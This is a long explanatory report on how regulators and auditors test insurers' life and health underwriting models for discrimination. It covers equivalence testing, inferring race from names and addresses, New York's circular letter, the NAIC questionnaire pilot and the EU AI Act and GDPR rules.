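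The 16 flags are not separate evidence of proxy discrimination, because the size of the change mostly repeats the first finding. Algebraically, the change equals the insurer's minority surcharge multiplied by a number that describes how risk and race are related across the zip codes, and that number is nearly the same for every insurer. For each of the six insurers that Huang and Hooker set out in detail, the change is about 9% of the surcharge, with both on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the change by the coefficient then penalises insurers whose prices follow the state's risk figure only weakly, so a tolerance in dollars would be easier to defend.

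The data are also limited because the losses date from 2012 to 2014, the quotes are almost a decade old, and neither dataset describes individuals. An insurer's own claims data might justify part of its surcharge, as the industry argued when ProPublica published its analysis. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method and draw no conclusions about intent.

Their corrections apply to any fixed pricing formula, including a life insurer's rate table. But the final price of fully underwritten life insurance depends on medical evidence, so an outsider couldn't repeat the audit, and a regulator would need the insurer's own files. Outsiders can still collect quotes for short-term health plans, as KFF did.

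### Making the insurer show that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, so small insurers can pass with large gaps, as they could under Colorado's draft. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the insurer must produce enough evidence to reject it. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic medicine behaves like the original.

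The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, a range of values compatible with the data. The insurer passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is "insufficient information" and the auditor needs more data. The table applies this test to the approval example from Colorado, with a tolerance of five points and a 90% approval rate for White applicants in each case.

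| White and Black applicants | Measured gap | 90% interval | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 2,000 | 2 points | 0.7 to 3.3 | Testing stops | Pass |
| 16,000 and 2,000 | 4 points | 2.7 to 5.3 | Testing stops | Insufficient information |
| 16,000 and 2,000 | 6 points | 4.6 to 7.4 | Testing continues | Insufficient information |
| 16,000 and 2,000 | 8 points | 6.5 to 9.5 | Testing continues | Fail |
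| 800 and 100 | 6 points | −0.3 to 12.3 | Testing stops | Insufficient information |

The small insurer in the last row no longer escapes, but it can't easily pass either. The number of applicants an insurer needs to pass is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between its true gap and the limit, so one with a true gap of 4 points needs about nine times as many as one with a gap of 2. Few life insurers would have enough applicants in Colorado alone, so a regulator would have to let them combine data from several years or states.

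An audit's result also depends on the tolerance it uses. Huang and Hooker required the Illinois insurers to meet two tolerances. The gap could be no more than 5% of the average premium, as in Colorado's draft, and the price ratio had to fall within the four-fifths range used in employment law. All 34 insurers failed this combined test. On the four-fifths range alone, 17 would have passed, 9 failed and 8 had insufficient information.

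Some regulators may prefer the opposite burden of proof. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test that finds a violation only when the data show that the gap exceeds the tolerance. In the table, only the insurer with the 8-point gap would clearly be in violation under this test. The paper also proposes a more sensitive version for early warnings, which produces more false alarms. A regulator could use the sensitive test to choose whom to examine, the strict one before imposing a penalty, and an equivalence test before clearing an insurer.

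Equivalence testing makes errors in inferred race more dangerous. Suppose an insurer's true gap is 6 points, which exceeds the tolerance, but errors in inferred race shrink the measured gap to 4.5, which doesn't. If the insurer is large enough, the confidence interval around 4.5 will be narrow and the insurer will pass. A regulator needs better data on race before it clears insurers this way.

### Getting better data on race

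An auditor who has no data on each applicant's race can still report a range for the gap in approval rates between racial groups. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that names and addresses generally can't determine the exact gap, however many records the auditor has. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and zip code, 30 of them Black and 70 White, and the insurer approves 80. If all 20 refused applicants were Black, the approval rate would be 33% for Black applicants and 100% for White applicants. If all 20 were White, the rates would be 100% for Black applicants and 71% for White applicants. The data fit both cases equally well, so a single estimate of the gap is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

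Kallus and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data. They tested the method on almost 15,000 American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with county and income as clues to race. The ranges contained the true gap but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Surnames would have narrowed them but weren't available. The ranges were much narrower in a study of drug doses that used genetic data as clues, but an insurer has good legal reasons not to hold such data. In an equivalence test, a wide range would lead to a verdict of insufficient information, which is accurate but doesn't help a regulator who has to decide.

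The most direct alternative is to ask people their race. Health plans lack race data on most members because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination, according to Kallus and colleagues. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, and asks about race only after deciding. If 60% of the approved and 30% of the refused reply, the approval rates among those who reply are 94.7% and 91.3%, so the 6-point gap appears to be only 3.4 points. An insurer should therefore ask before it decides and keep the answers from its underwriters.

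The insurer doesn't need every applicant to give their race. If a random sample did, the insurer could work out how often its inferred labels were wrong. In the earlier example, it would find that the labels shrink the gap by a quarter, and could divide the measured 4.5 points by 0.75 to recover the true 6. It could also use the sample to check the correction's assumption that mislabelled people are typical of their groups, which was false in North Carolina.

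A trusted third party can hold the data on protected traits so that the insurer never sees it. Xin and colleagues recommend this approach, and the British government has also explored it. In *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, the insurer sends its rating variables and claims to a third party, which holds deliberately blurred data on the protected trait, trains the pricing model and returns it. The insurer can transform its variables before sending them, which protects its methods but makes the model harder to explain. An audit needs less, because the third party would only have to return the gap for each group.

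Such a body could also link existing records instead of asking customers. Linking credit files to individual records of race revealed bias in credit scores that estimating race from postcodes had hidden. In the six states whose voter files record race, an auditor could match a life insurer's applicants to those files, although people not registered to vote would be missing. Colorado is not one of the six, so an audit there would need other records or customers' cooperation.

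## New York's guidance and examinations by other US states

Regulators must also decide what an insurer has to do when an audit finds a gap. Colorado's draft would require the insurer to correct any external variable whose coefficient changes when race is added to the regression. New York lets an insurer keep a variable that produces a gap if it has a good reason for using it and has looked for a fairer model that would work nearly as well. Most other states have told insurers to document how they control their models, and twelve states spent much of 2026 testing a questionnaire for examiners.

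### Which models the New York letter covers

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. A circular letter explains how a regulator expects companies to comply with existing law. According to Newsday, this one is relevant to about 1,960 companies, including life insurers and some health insurers. It covers underwriting and pricing but not marketing or claims.

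The letter applies to both external consumer data and AI systems that supplement traditional underwriting. MassMutual's 2019 score would therefore probably need testing in New York, although Colorado's law would probably exempt it. Prescription records, driving records and criminal history searches do not count as external data.

Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* that other American rules prohibit discriminatory outcomes, whereas New York expects insurers to test a model before using it. Insurers must then retest it regularly and after any major change. They must also be able to show a statistically significant and rational relationship between each external variable and the risk.

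### Three steps for one variable

Suppose a life insurer wants its underwriting model to use public records of how many times an applicant has moved house in the past five years. It tests the new model on 8,000 White and 2,000 Black past applicants of similar age and health.

The first step is to check for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. The model approves 94% of the White applicants and 88% of the Black applicants. DFS encourages insurers to use several measures, and here they give different impressions. The adverse impact ratio, which is the Black approval rate divided by the White approval rate, is 0.94 and looks harmless, but the odds of refusal are 2.1 times as high for Black applicants. The gap is about nine standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. DFS sets no numerical threshold, but an insurer would struggle to argue that this gap is negligible. If there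 were no sign of an adverse effect, the assessment would end here.

The second step is to look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Suppose that among applicants of the same age and health, those who moved three or more times died at 1.3 times the rate of the others, and that this holds separately among Black and White applicants. The insurer can then argue that moving often reflects insecure work or interrupted medical care, both of which plausibly shorten lives. If the pattern disappeared within each group, the variable would be predicting death only because it correlates with race, and the insurer would have to change the model and return to the first step. The letter's three steps do not define "fair", but the word seems to require more than accuracy, since a race-based mortality table is also accurate.

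In the third step, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory alternative that would still reasonably meet its business needs. Here it tries three other models and sets each one's cut-off so that each model approves the same total number of people.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Expected claims over ten years per $100,000 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
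| With house moves | 94.0% | 88.0% | 6.0 points | $2,000 |
| Prescription refills instead of moves | 93.7% | 89.2% | 4.5 points | $2,010 |
| With moves, race averaged out in training | 93.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 points | $2,020 |
| Without moves | 93.4% | 90.4% | 3.0 points | $2,060 |

Replacing house moves with a record of whether people collect their prescriptions on time costs $10 a policy and removes a quarter of the gap, so the insurer could hardly refuse it. Dropping house moves without a replacement halves the gap but raises claims by 3%, and the insurer could reasonably say that this doesn't meet its needs. The insurer must then repeat the test from the first step on whichever model it adopts. When it finds no better alternative, it may use the model but must search again at least once a year.

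The third model presents a legal problem because its averaging formula needs race in the training data. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) reports that a model must not use, or be "based in any way on", a protected class. If DFS reads that literally, an insurer can't use the most direct method of removing a proxy effect. It could still use race to compare finished models, because the three steps depend on such comparisons.

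### The search as part of the objective

An insurer that follows the three steps no longer trains its model only to predict deaths as accurately as possible. It has to solve something closer to this:

minimise the gap between groups,
subject to expected claims ≤ (1 + t) × expected claims under the most accurate model.

Here t is the largest loss of accuracy that still "reasonably" meets the insurer's needs. In the example, the insurer keeps its original model if t is zero. It chooses the model with prescription refills if t is 0.5%, the averaged model if t is 1% and that model is lawful, and the model without moves if t is 3%. DFS doesn't specify t, so each insurer has to choose a value and defend it.

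The search covers methods as well as variables, so an insurer could also change the target the model predicts, as the researchers did with the 2019 health algorithm. They would not have found their fairer models by dropping inputs one at a time.

The three steps resemble a disparate impact case in American employment law, where an employee who sues has to identify a less harmful practice that the employer should have used. New York instead requires the insurer to look for one, document the search and repeat it every year. That makes sense because an applicant refused life insurance has no access to the model or the data, but the insurer would often prefer not to find an alternative.

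The search can mislead an honest insurer too. If the insurer tries a hundred models and picks the one with the smallest gap, part of that model's advantage will be luck. The insurer should therefore measure the gap again on applicants it didn't use in the search.

### Cost, vagueness and missing race data

DFS published a draft in January 2024 and took comments from insurers, trade associations and others. It then softened some of its expectations, and these changes suggest what insurers objected to. It declined to relax its expectations about board oversight and outside vendors.

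In response to concern about missing race data, DFS clarified that an insurer need only test for traits that it already knows or can reasonably infer, and need not collect more data. DFS mentions inference from surnames and addresses without endorsing it. The limit makes testing cheaper, but it leaves out traits that nobody can infer from an application, such as sexual orientation. Inferred race is also a weak basis for the third step. Its errors depend partly on where people live, and the number of times they move may too, so the test could rank two similar models in the wrong order.

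Vagueness is harder to fix. In the example, an insurer could reach opposite conclusions by reporting either the ratio of 0.94 or the odds of 2.1. Even lawyers who specialise in insurance describe the letter differently. Mayer Brown reports that DFS dropped a requirement for insurers to demonstrate that external data do not act as a proxy, and now asks whether using correlated data is a "business necessity". Alvarez and colleagues write that insurers should still demonstrate this, and describe the test as a legitimate business "purpose", which is easier to meet. However, an insurer can't adjust its model to land just below a vague standard, as it could with a fixed threshold.

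Cost is the strongest objection for a small insurer that buys its score from a vendor. It can't retrain the score, so in its search for alternatives it can only try other vendors or give the score less weight. DFS suggests that contracts should include audit rights "where appropriate and available", but a small insurer may not be able to get them. Either way, the insurer remains responsible for the score and is not allowed to rely on the vendor's assurances alone.

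The letter requires insurers to explain their decisions to applicants as well as test their models. An insurer that refuses someone or charges them more should name the specific source of the information behind the decision, and may not withhold it because a vendor's algorithm is secret. If an applicant doesn't qualify to skip the medical examination, the insurer has 15 days to explain why and must let them check the data for errors.

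### The commissioners' bulletin and surveys

Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* (2024) notes that New York's letter does not follow the model bulletin of the NAIC, the state regulators' association. The bulletin, adopted in December 2023, asks insurers for a written programme for governing AI in every part of their business, and lists the documents that regulators may request in an investigation. It doesn't have the three steps, and its drafters described it as interpreting existing law.

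Even so, the property insurers' trade group objected to the word "bias". According to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text*, the group argued that the legal standard in insurance is unfair discrimination. The distinction matters because the traditional standard permits any gap between racial groups that reflects a difference in risk. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports that consumer advocates, by contrast, were disappointed that the bulletin left out elements on discrimination that were in the NAIC's earlier AI principles.

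More than half of the states have adopted the bulletin or similar guidance, according to NAIC's *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order*. In the NAIC's survey of health insurers, published in 2025, 84% of 93 companies used AI, a much higher share than in the earlier life insurance survey. Because a count of users does not show whether a model is fair, examiners also have to ask about particular models.

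### What examiners ask about a high-risk model

The NAIC's questionnaire, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, has four parts. An insurer first counts its AI systems in each area of work, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. It then describes its governance programme, details its high-risk models, and lists the types of data they use. An examiner can stop after the first part if the insurer uses little AI.

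For each high-risk model, the August 2026 draft, published by NAIC (2026), asks for:

- its purpose, type, version and start date
- who developed it, and whether the insurer can modify it
- its limitations and how it could harm consumers
- whether it makes decisions by itself, recommends them or only supplies information
- how the insurer tests it for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination, and when it last did so
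- how the insurer checks that it complies with the law
- any action that regulators have taken over it

The insurer decides which models are high-risk, although the examiner can ask how it decided. Insurers can answer the questions on discrimination with a description, because the questions don't require approval rates by group or specify any measure. The list also has no question about what outcome the model learned to predict, so the developer of the 2019 health algorithm could have answered every question truthfully without revealing that the algorithm predicted cost. States may add their own questions, and one about the predicted outcome would be useful.

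The section on data is more useful for identifying possible proxies. It lists 25 kinds of data, including education, income, criminal convictions, social media, voice analysis and genetic information, with questions about how the model uses each one and whether a vendor supplied it.

### The twelve-state pilot

Ten states agreed to try the questionnaire: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The pilot covered life, health and property insurers, started in March 2026 and was due to run until the end of September. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes states using the questionnaire in examinations of insurers' conduct, in financial examinations and in general inquiries.

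The public results so far concern the questionnaire more than the insurers' models, because examination rules keep companies' answers confidential. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists the changes staff made after feedback from states and companies. Staff separated AI systems from the individual models inside them, defined AI agents, and explained how to decide which models are large enough to matter. They now explicitly ask for an inventory of models, which earlier drafts only implied. New questions cover how insurers oversee vendors' models and explain a model's decisions.

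The staff also had to decide whether ordinary statistical models count as AI. Several commenters wanted to exclude generalised linear models, the standard regressions that insurers have long used for pricing. The August draft keeps them, counts them separately and warns that they can also cause unfair discrimination. That is right for underwriting, because simple models can learn proxies too. Life insurers also asked regulators to leave out algorithms that don't make decisions on their own. Regulators refused because such algorithms still influence the people who decide (NAIC, 2026).

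Examiners probably hear answers like those Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best described to the regulators in August. He told them that insurers typically say they don't use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. Their most consistent answer on governance is that a human is involved, but he had seen little documentation to support it. He suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged a model's result and changed it. This is a better test than a written policy because underwriters can catch risks the model misses, as MassMutual's own comparison showed, but only if they are free to disagree with it.

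Insurers' main fear was that the pilot would become an examination. In a December 2025 letter, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle of the ACLI, the life insurers' association, asked that participation be voluntary and that there be no penalties during the pilot. They also wanted to remove the section on data, which they called overly burdensome and unclear. Other commenters pointed out that only the developer of a large language model knows what data it was trained on. In *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, ACLI, AHIP and six other trade associations asked for another draft to comment on. Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's advice to insurers, warned that a request to complete the tool could work as an early examination and influence which companies regulators look at next.

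Regulators accepted some of this. They added a statement that the questions create no new requirements, and an insurer can submit an existing inventory in place of the first part. But they kept the section on data and deliberately kept the pilot broad. Commissioner Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin explained that the pilot states' experience would help to narrow it later, according to minutes from NAIC (2026).

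Consumer advocates have criticised the NAIC's work for the opposite reason. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) reports their view that it is "devoid of any guidance". This is a fair description of the questionnaire, which can show that an insurer has no test for discrimination but sets no standard for the insurer to meet. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, has defended this approach, arguing that regulators need to understand what insurers are doing before they write further rules. The NAIC planned to consider a final version of the questionnaire at its autumn meeting in November 2026.

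### Connecticut and California

Some states are going further. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) adopted its version of the bulletin in February 2024 and added a yearly certification for insurers based in the state. In early December 2026 it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, according to Rodriguez (2026). The proposal would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems.

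The second requirement suits AI agents, which can look up records, change a policy or issue a payment without a person approving each step. A yearly test can catch a slightly unfair pricing model, which does its harm gradually, but an agent that starts refusing applicants by mistake could refuse thousands before the next test. Imsirovic told regulators that most insurers were still only trying out agents, mainly on low-stakes work, so Connecticut would be regulating underwriting by agents before the practice is common. How much the testing requirement adds for ordinary models will depend on whether Connecticut specifies a measure or, like New York, lets insurers choose one.

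California is still collecting information. Its insurance department has sent insurers a survey on how they use and govern AI and on the role of vendors, with answers due on 30 December 2026, and will hold a public workshop on 15 December. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the department will use the survey and the workshop to decide whether it needs new safeguards.

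### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 left insurance regulation mainly to the states. Under the Act, a federal statute overrides a state insurance law only if it deals specifically with insurance.

Two of President Trump's executive orders in 2025 are relevant to what states ask of insurers. The April order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The December order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome. It criticised Colorado's general law on algorithmic discrimination, which is separate from the state's 2021 insurance law.

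The NAIC objected that a federal order on AI could disrupt established protections against discrimination, and that legal uncertainty could delay insurers' business decisions. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to and while Congress had stalled.

Legal requirements for life insurers have changed little. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state statute, so New York's letter and Colorado's 2021 Act still apply. Federal disparate impact rules already barely applied to individual life insurance, because the main ones concern employment, housing and programmes that receive federal money. The July 2026 change to Title VI has reduced federal oversight of health insurers more, because many of them receive such money.

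The retreat does make one kind of correction riskier. An insurer that set a lower cut-off for Black applicants would be treating people differently by race, which federal civil rights law still forbids in private contracts. It is less clear whether an insurer may choose one model over another because it narrows a racial gap. The closest guidance is an employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard promotion exam results because of the racial pattern among those who passed. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. By analogy, an insurer takes less legal risk if it searches for alternatives before launching a model, as New York expects, than if it reverses decisions it has already made.

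## European Union rules for life and health insurance models

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act of 2024, a general law on artificial intelligence, classes models that price individual life and health risks as "high-risk". Developers and users of these models were to face special duties from August 2026, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. Until then, European insurers are bound mainly by data protection law and older insurance rules.

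### Which insurance models are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance (point 5(c)). According to the Act's preamble, a badly designed system could exclude people from cover or discriminate against them, with serious consequences for their health and livelihood. Insurers may still use AI for these purposes, but the systems must meet extra requirements.

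The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are not binding but explain how the Commission interprets the list. They define risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk in order to offer, refuse, change or revoke cover.

| Use | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Accepting and pricing life or health insurance | Yes |
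| The same for long-term care cover, personal pensions and life cover sold with a loan | Yes |
| Car and home insurance | No |
| Deciding whether a health claim is valid and how much to pay | No |
| Designing a new life product | No, if the system assesses no individual |
| Detecting fraud | No, if it is a separate system |
| Calculating the insurer's capital requirement | No, if the system has no other use |

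One of the Commission's examples of a model covered by the rules predicts a group's yearly medical costs and adds expenses and a profit margin. A model that sets only the margin, by predicting which customers will compare prices, would therefore probably be covered too. The Dutch formula for payments between health insurers probably would not be, because it doesn't set anyone's premium or decide whether they get insurance.

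A system that cancels a policy because the customer failed to mention an illness is high-risk, since it revokes cover, but one that rejects a claim for the same reason may not be, because the rules leave out claims. The customer loses the payout either way.

An insurer can't avoid the high-risk classification by having an underwriter approve each result. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, as a mortality score does. Software that summarises medical records has a better chance of qualifying for the exemption. But if an underwriter reads the summary instead of the records, the summary influences the decision, and under the draft the insurer would have to count the software as part of the high-risk system.

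### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the AI Act and moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

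An insurer that starts using a system before 2 December 2027 has to comply with these duties only if it later makes "significant changes" to the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private life insurer therefore has a reason to launch its model early and then leave the design alone. The amended text does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining the same model on more recent death data would count.

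### What the Act would require of a mortality model

Under the Act, an insurer that builds its own mortality score is both the "provider" (developer) and the "deployer" (user). If it buys the score from a reinsurer, the reinsurer is the provider and has most of the design duties. Providers of insurance models check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

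Under the Act, the provider has to state the system's intended purpose and, in the technical documentation, what it is "designed to optimise for". A life insurer would have to write down whether its model predicts deaths, past underwriting decisions or lapses. The American regulators' questionnaire has no such question. The Act doesn't forbid any of these targets, but it lets a supervisor see which one the insurer chose.

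Article 10 requires the provider to record its assumptions about what the training data measure, make sure that the data represent the people the system will be used on, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An insurer's own claims records omit deaths among people it refused, so an insurer using them would have to address that gap. An insurer using a score trained on data from British people to price policies in Slovakia would have to show that the score works there.

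Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare along with the measure it used. The documentation must also give the accuracy for particular groups. Suppose a model predicts 200 deaths among an insurer's customers, 150 of them men and 50 women, and 200 customers die, 130 of them men and 70 women. The total is correct, but women's deaths are 40% above the prediction. The insurer would have to report this difference, though the Act sets no limit on its size.

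Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. The underwriter must be able to understand the score's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and override it. Underwriters can catch risks that the model misses, as MassMutual's did, only if the insurer gives them more information than the score and enough time to review it.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

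European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, genetic data and sexual orientation. This makes it hard for an insurer to check whether its model is biased against an ethnic group. The AI Act had a narrow exception that let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this exception into a new Article 4a and widened it, so deployers may now use it too.

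The insurer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must limit access to the special category data, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. Sex and age are not special categories, so the insurer can test for bias by sex or age without the exception.

The exception suits the averaging formula because the insurer could delete the ethnicity data before quoting any prices. But New York's guidance could rule out the formula.

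Two of the conditions could make a good audit harder. The insurer is not allowed to transmit the sensitive data to other parties or give them access, so it could struggle to follow some researchers' recommendation that an independent body hold the data. And if it deletes the data after each correction, it may have to collect them again when it retrains the model.

Article 4a is already in force, so an insurer can test now, although the high-risk duties are not yet in force. But the exception only makes the data lawful to use. An insurer whose customers decline to state their ethnicity would still need a way to estimate it.

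### No prescribed fairness measure

The Act does not prescribe demographic parity, calibration or any other fairness measure. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose. This is close to New York's approach, except that the Act does not require insurers to search each year for a less discriminatory model. A European standard could eventually add more specific requirements.

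The Act refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", so other laws determine which discrimination it covers. The insurance pricing blog Burning Cost (2026) reports an analysis by the researcher Kristof Meding, which found that the Act doesn't specify which of these laws governs insurance and that the laws lead to different results.

EU law bars insurers from charging individuals different premiums based on sex, as the ruling on sex-neutral pricing established. A directive from 2000 forbids direct discrimination based on race or ethnic origin. It also forbids neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. No comparable directive covers age, disability or religion outside employment, so national law matters more for those characteristics.

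Under EU rules, a mortality model can use age openly, but a credit-based input that disadvantages an ethnic group needs a justification. The insurer must show that the input is necessary, and would struggle to do so if medical records gave nearly the same accuracy. An insurer that only calculated one parity figure for every trait would not know whether it had complied with any of these rules.

### The assessment of effects on people's rights

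Article 27 requires an insurer to assess a high-risk model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it to price life or health insurance. Most private companies that deploy high-risk systems have no such duty. The insurer must describe how and how often it will use the model, who is likely to be affected, and how they could be harmed. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

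One harm from a mortality model would be that people refused life cover may be unable to get a mortgage. People with short medical records might be at particular risk if the model predicts higher mortality when information is missing. A useful assessment would estimate how many applicants this affects and set out another way for them to apply, such as by taking a medical examination.

The insurer sends the results to the supervisory authority but doesn't have to publish them. Under the 2026 amendment, the insurer can reuse parts of its data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. This saves work, but a questionnaire designed for every kind of deployer may not cover how much the model's errors harm a particular group.

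### Automated decisions after SCHUFA

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone life insurance, or charging them far more for it, would probably have such an effect.

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided how this applies to scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her only general information and said the weights were a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

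The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to answer for the decision, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same reasoning should apply to a reinsurer that sells mortality scores, so the reinsurer can fall under Article 22 if an insurer relies strongly on them.

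Suppose underwriters at one insurer review 1,000 scores and change two of the resulting decisions. A court could conclude that the insurer draws strongly on the score. If the insurer argued that its underwriters agreed because the scores were right, it would need evidence that they had examined the cases, such as notes on borderline applicants. Human review of this kind can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it can't stop a model from being high-risk under the AI Act.

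Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. To use health data in these decisions, an insurer generally needs explicit consent or a specific law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer that relies on consent or the contract must still let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

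The applicant can also ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit assessment, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. A formula alone is not enough. For example, an insurer could tell an applicant that a blood pressure reading 15 points lower would have put them in the next lower price class.

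Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. The EU did not postpone that article, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an applicant may have trouble relying on the right before then.

### EIOPA's opinion

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, published an opinion in August 2025 on how insurers should govern AI. The opinion explains how existing insurance law, such as the Solvency II rules on insurers' capital and management, applies to AI, and it creates no new duties.

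EIOPA expects an insurer to assess the risk of each system and match its controls to that risk. The insurer should treat customers fairly, make reasonable efforts to remove bias from its data, monitor outcomes, keep records, and be able to explain results to the people who need them. Like the AI Act, EIOPA's opinion leaves the choice of fairness measure to the insurer.

The opinion is meant for systems that are neither banned nor high-risk under the Act, so it covers claims handling and car insurance but not life and health pricing. This exclusion made sense when the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but they have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, EIOPA's detailed guidance covers a claims tool, while a mortality model has neither that guidance nor the high-risk duties. The older insurance laws still apply to both, and a careful supervisor could hold the mortality model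 to the opinion's expectations.

### Health data that insurers may not use

Some European rules bar insurers from using particular health facts in underwriting, such as genetic results. A Belgian law of December 2020 covers fitness trackers and other connected devices. It prohibits life and health insurers from refusing individual applicants, or charging them more, for declining to wear one. Insurers also may not base acceptance, prices or the extent of cover on a customer's willingness to share the readings, which rules out discounts for active customers.

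Without the ban on discounts, people who kept their readings private would pay more, just as applicants who withhold genetic results can be at a disadvantage when others volunteer theirs.

Other rules protect people who have recovered from cancer. Since 2022, France has let them leave the illness off applications for mortgage insurance five years after treatment ends, if they have not relapsed. An EU directive that applies from November 2026 requires every member state to set a similar waiting period of at most 15 years for insurance linked to consumer credit.

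These rules restrict the use of the diagnosis, but a model might infer it from other data. Suppose 1% of applicants are protected survivors with expected claims of €8,000, compared with €5,000 for everyone else. If 90% of survivors and 1% of others have yearly scans, an applicant who has them has a 48% chance of being a survivor. A model that sees the scans but not the diagnosis would charge that applicant about €6,430, even if the scans revealed nothing else about risk. To respect the purpose of the rule, the insurer would have to remove the scans or average the model's predictions over the share of survivors among all applicants. Either would make the price €5,030 for everyone.

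### Disputes over the scope of the Act

Insurance Europe's *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions*, written while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, proposed listing as high-risk those systems that make or materially influence decisions on whether a person is eligible for life or health insurance. The trade association also wanted companies to be able to show that their system posed no significant risk. The final Act kept the broader reference to risk assessment and pricing, and it lets companies make that case only through its exemption for minor tasks.

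The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) argued that generalised linear models should not be high-risk by default, because people can interpret them and professionals already oversee them. It also asked the Commission not to duplicate controls that insurers face under Solvency II, the GDPR and the EU's rules on digital resilience. The request to avoid duplication is reasonable, since an insurer gains little from documenting one model three times. The argument about generalised linear models is weaker, because simple models can learn proxies too, and interpretability helps only if someone checks the model.

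The association also asked for additions to the list. It wanted compulsory car insurance mentioned explicitly and, according to European Pensions' *AI in pension allocation and annuity pricing should be treated as high-risk*, annuity pricing included. The Commission's draft covers personal pensions but not car insurance. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), the association's summary of its response to the draft, identifies the treatment of life and health pricing models as one of the main issues. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

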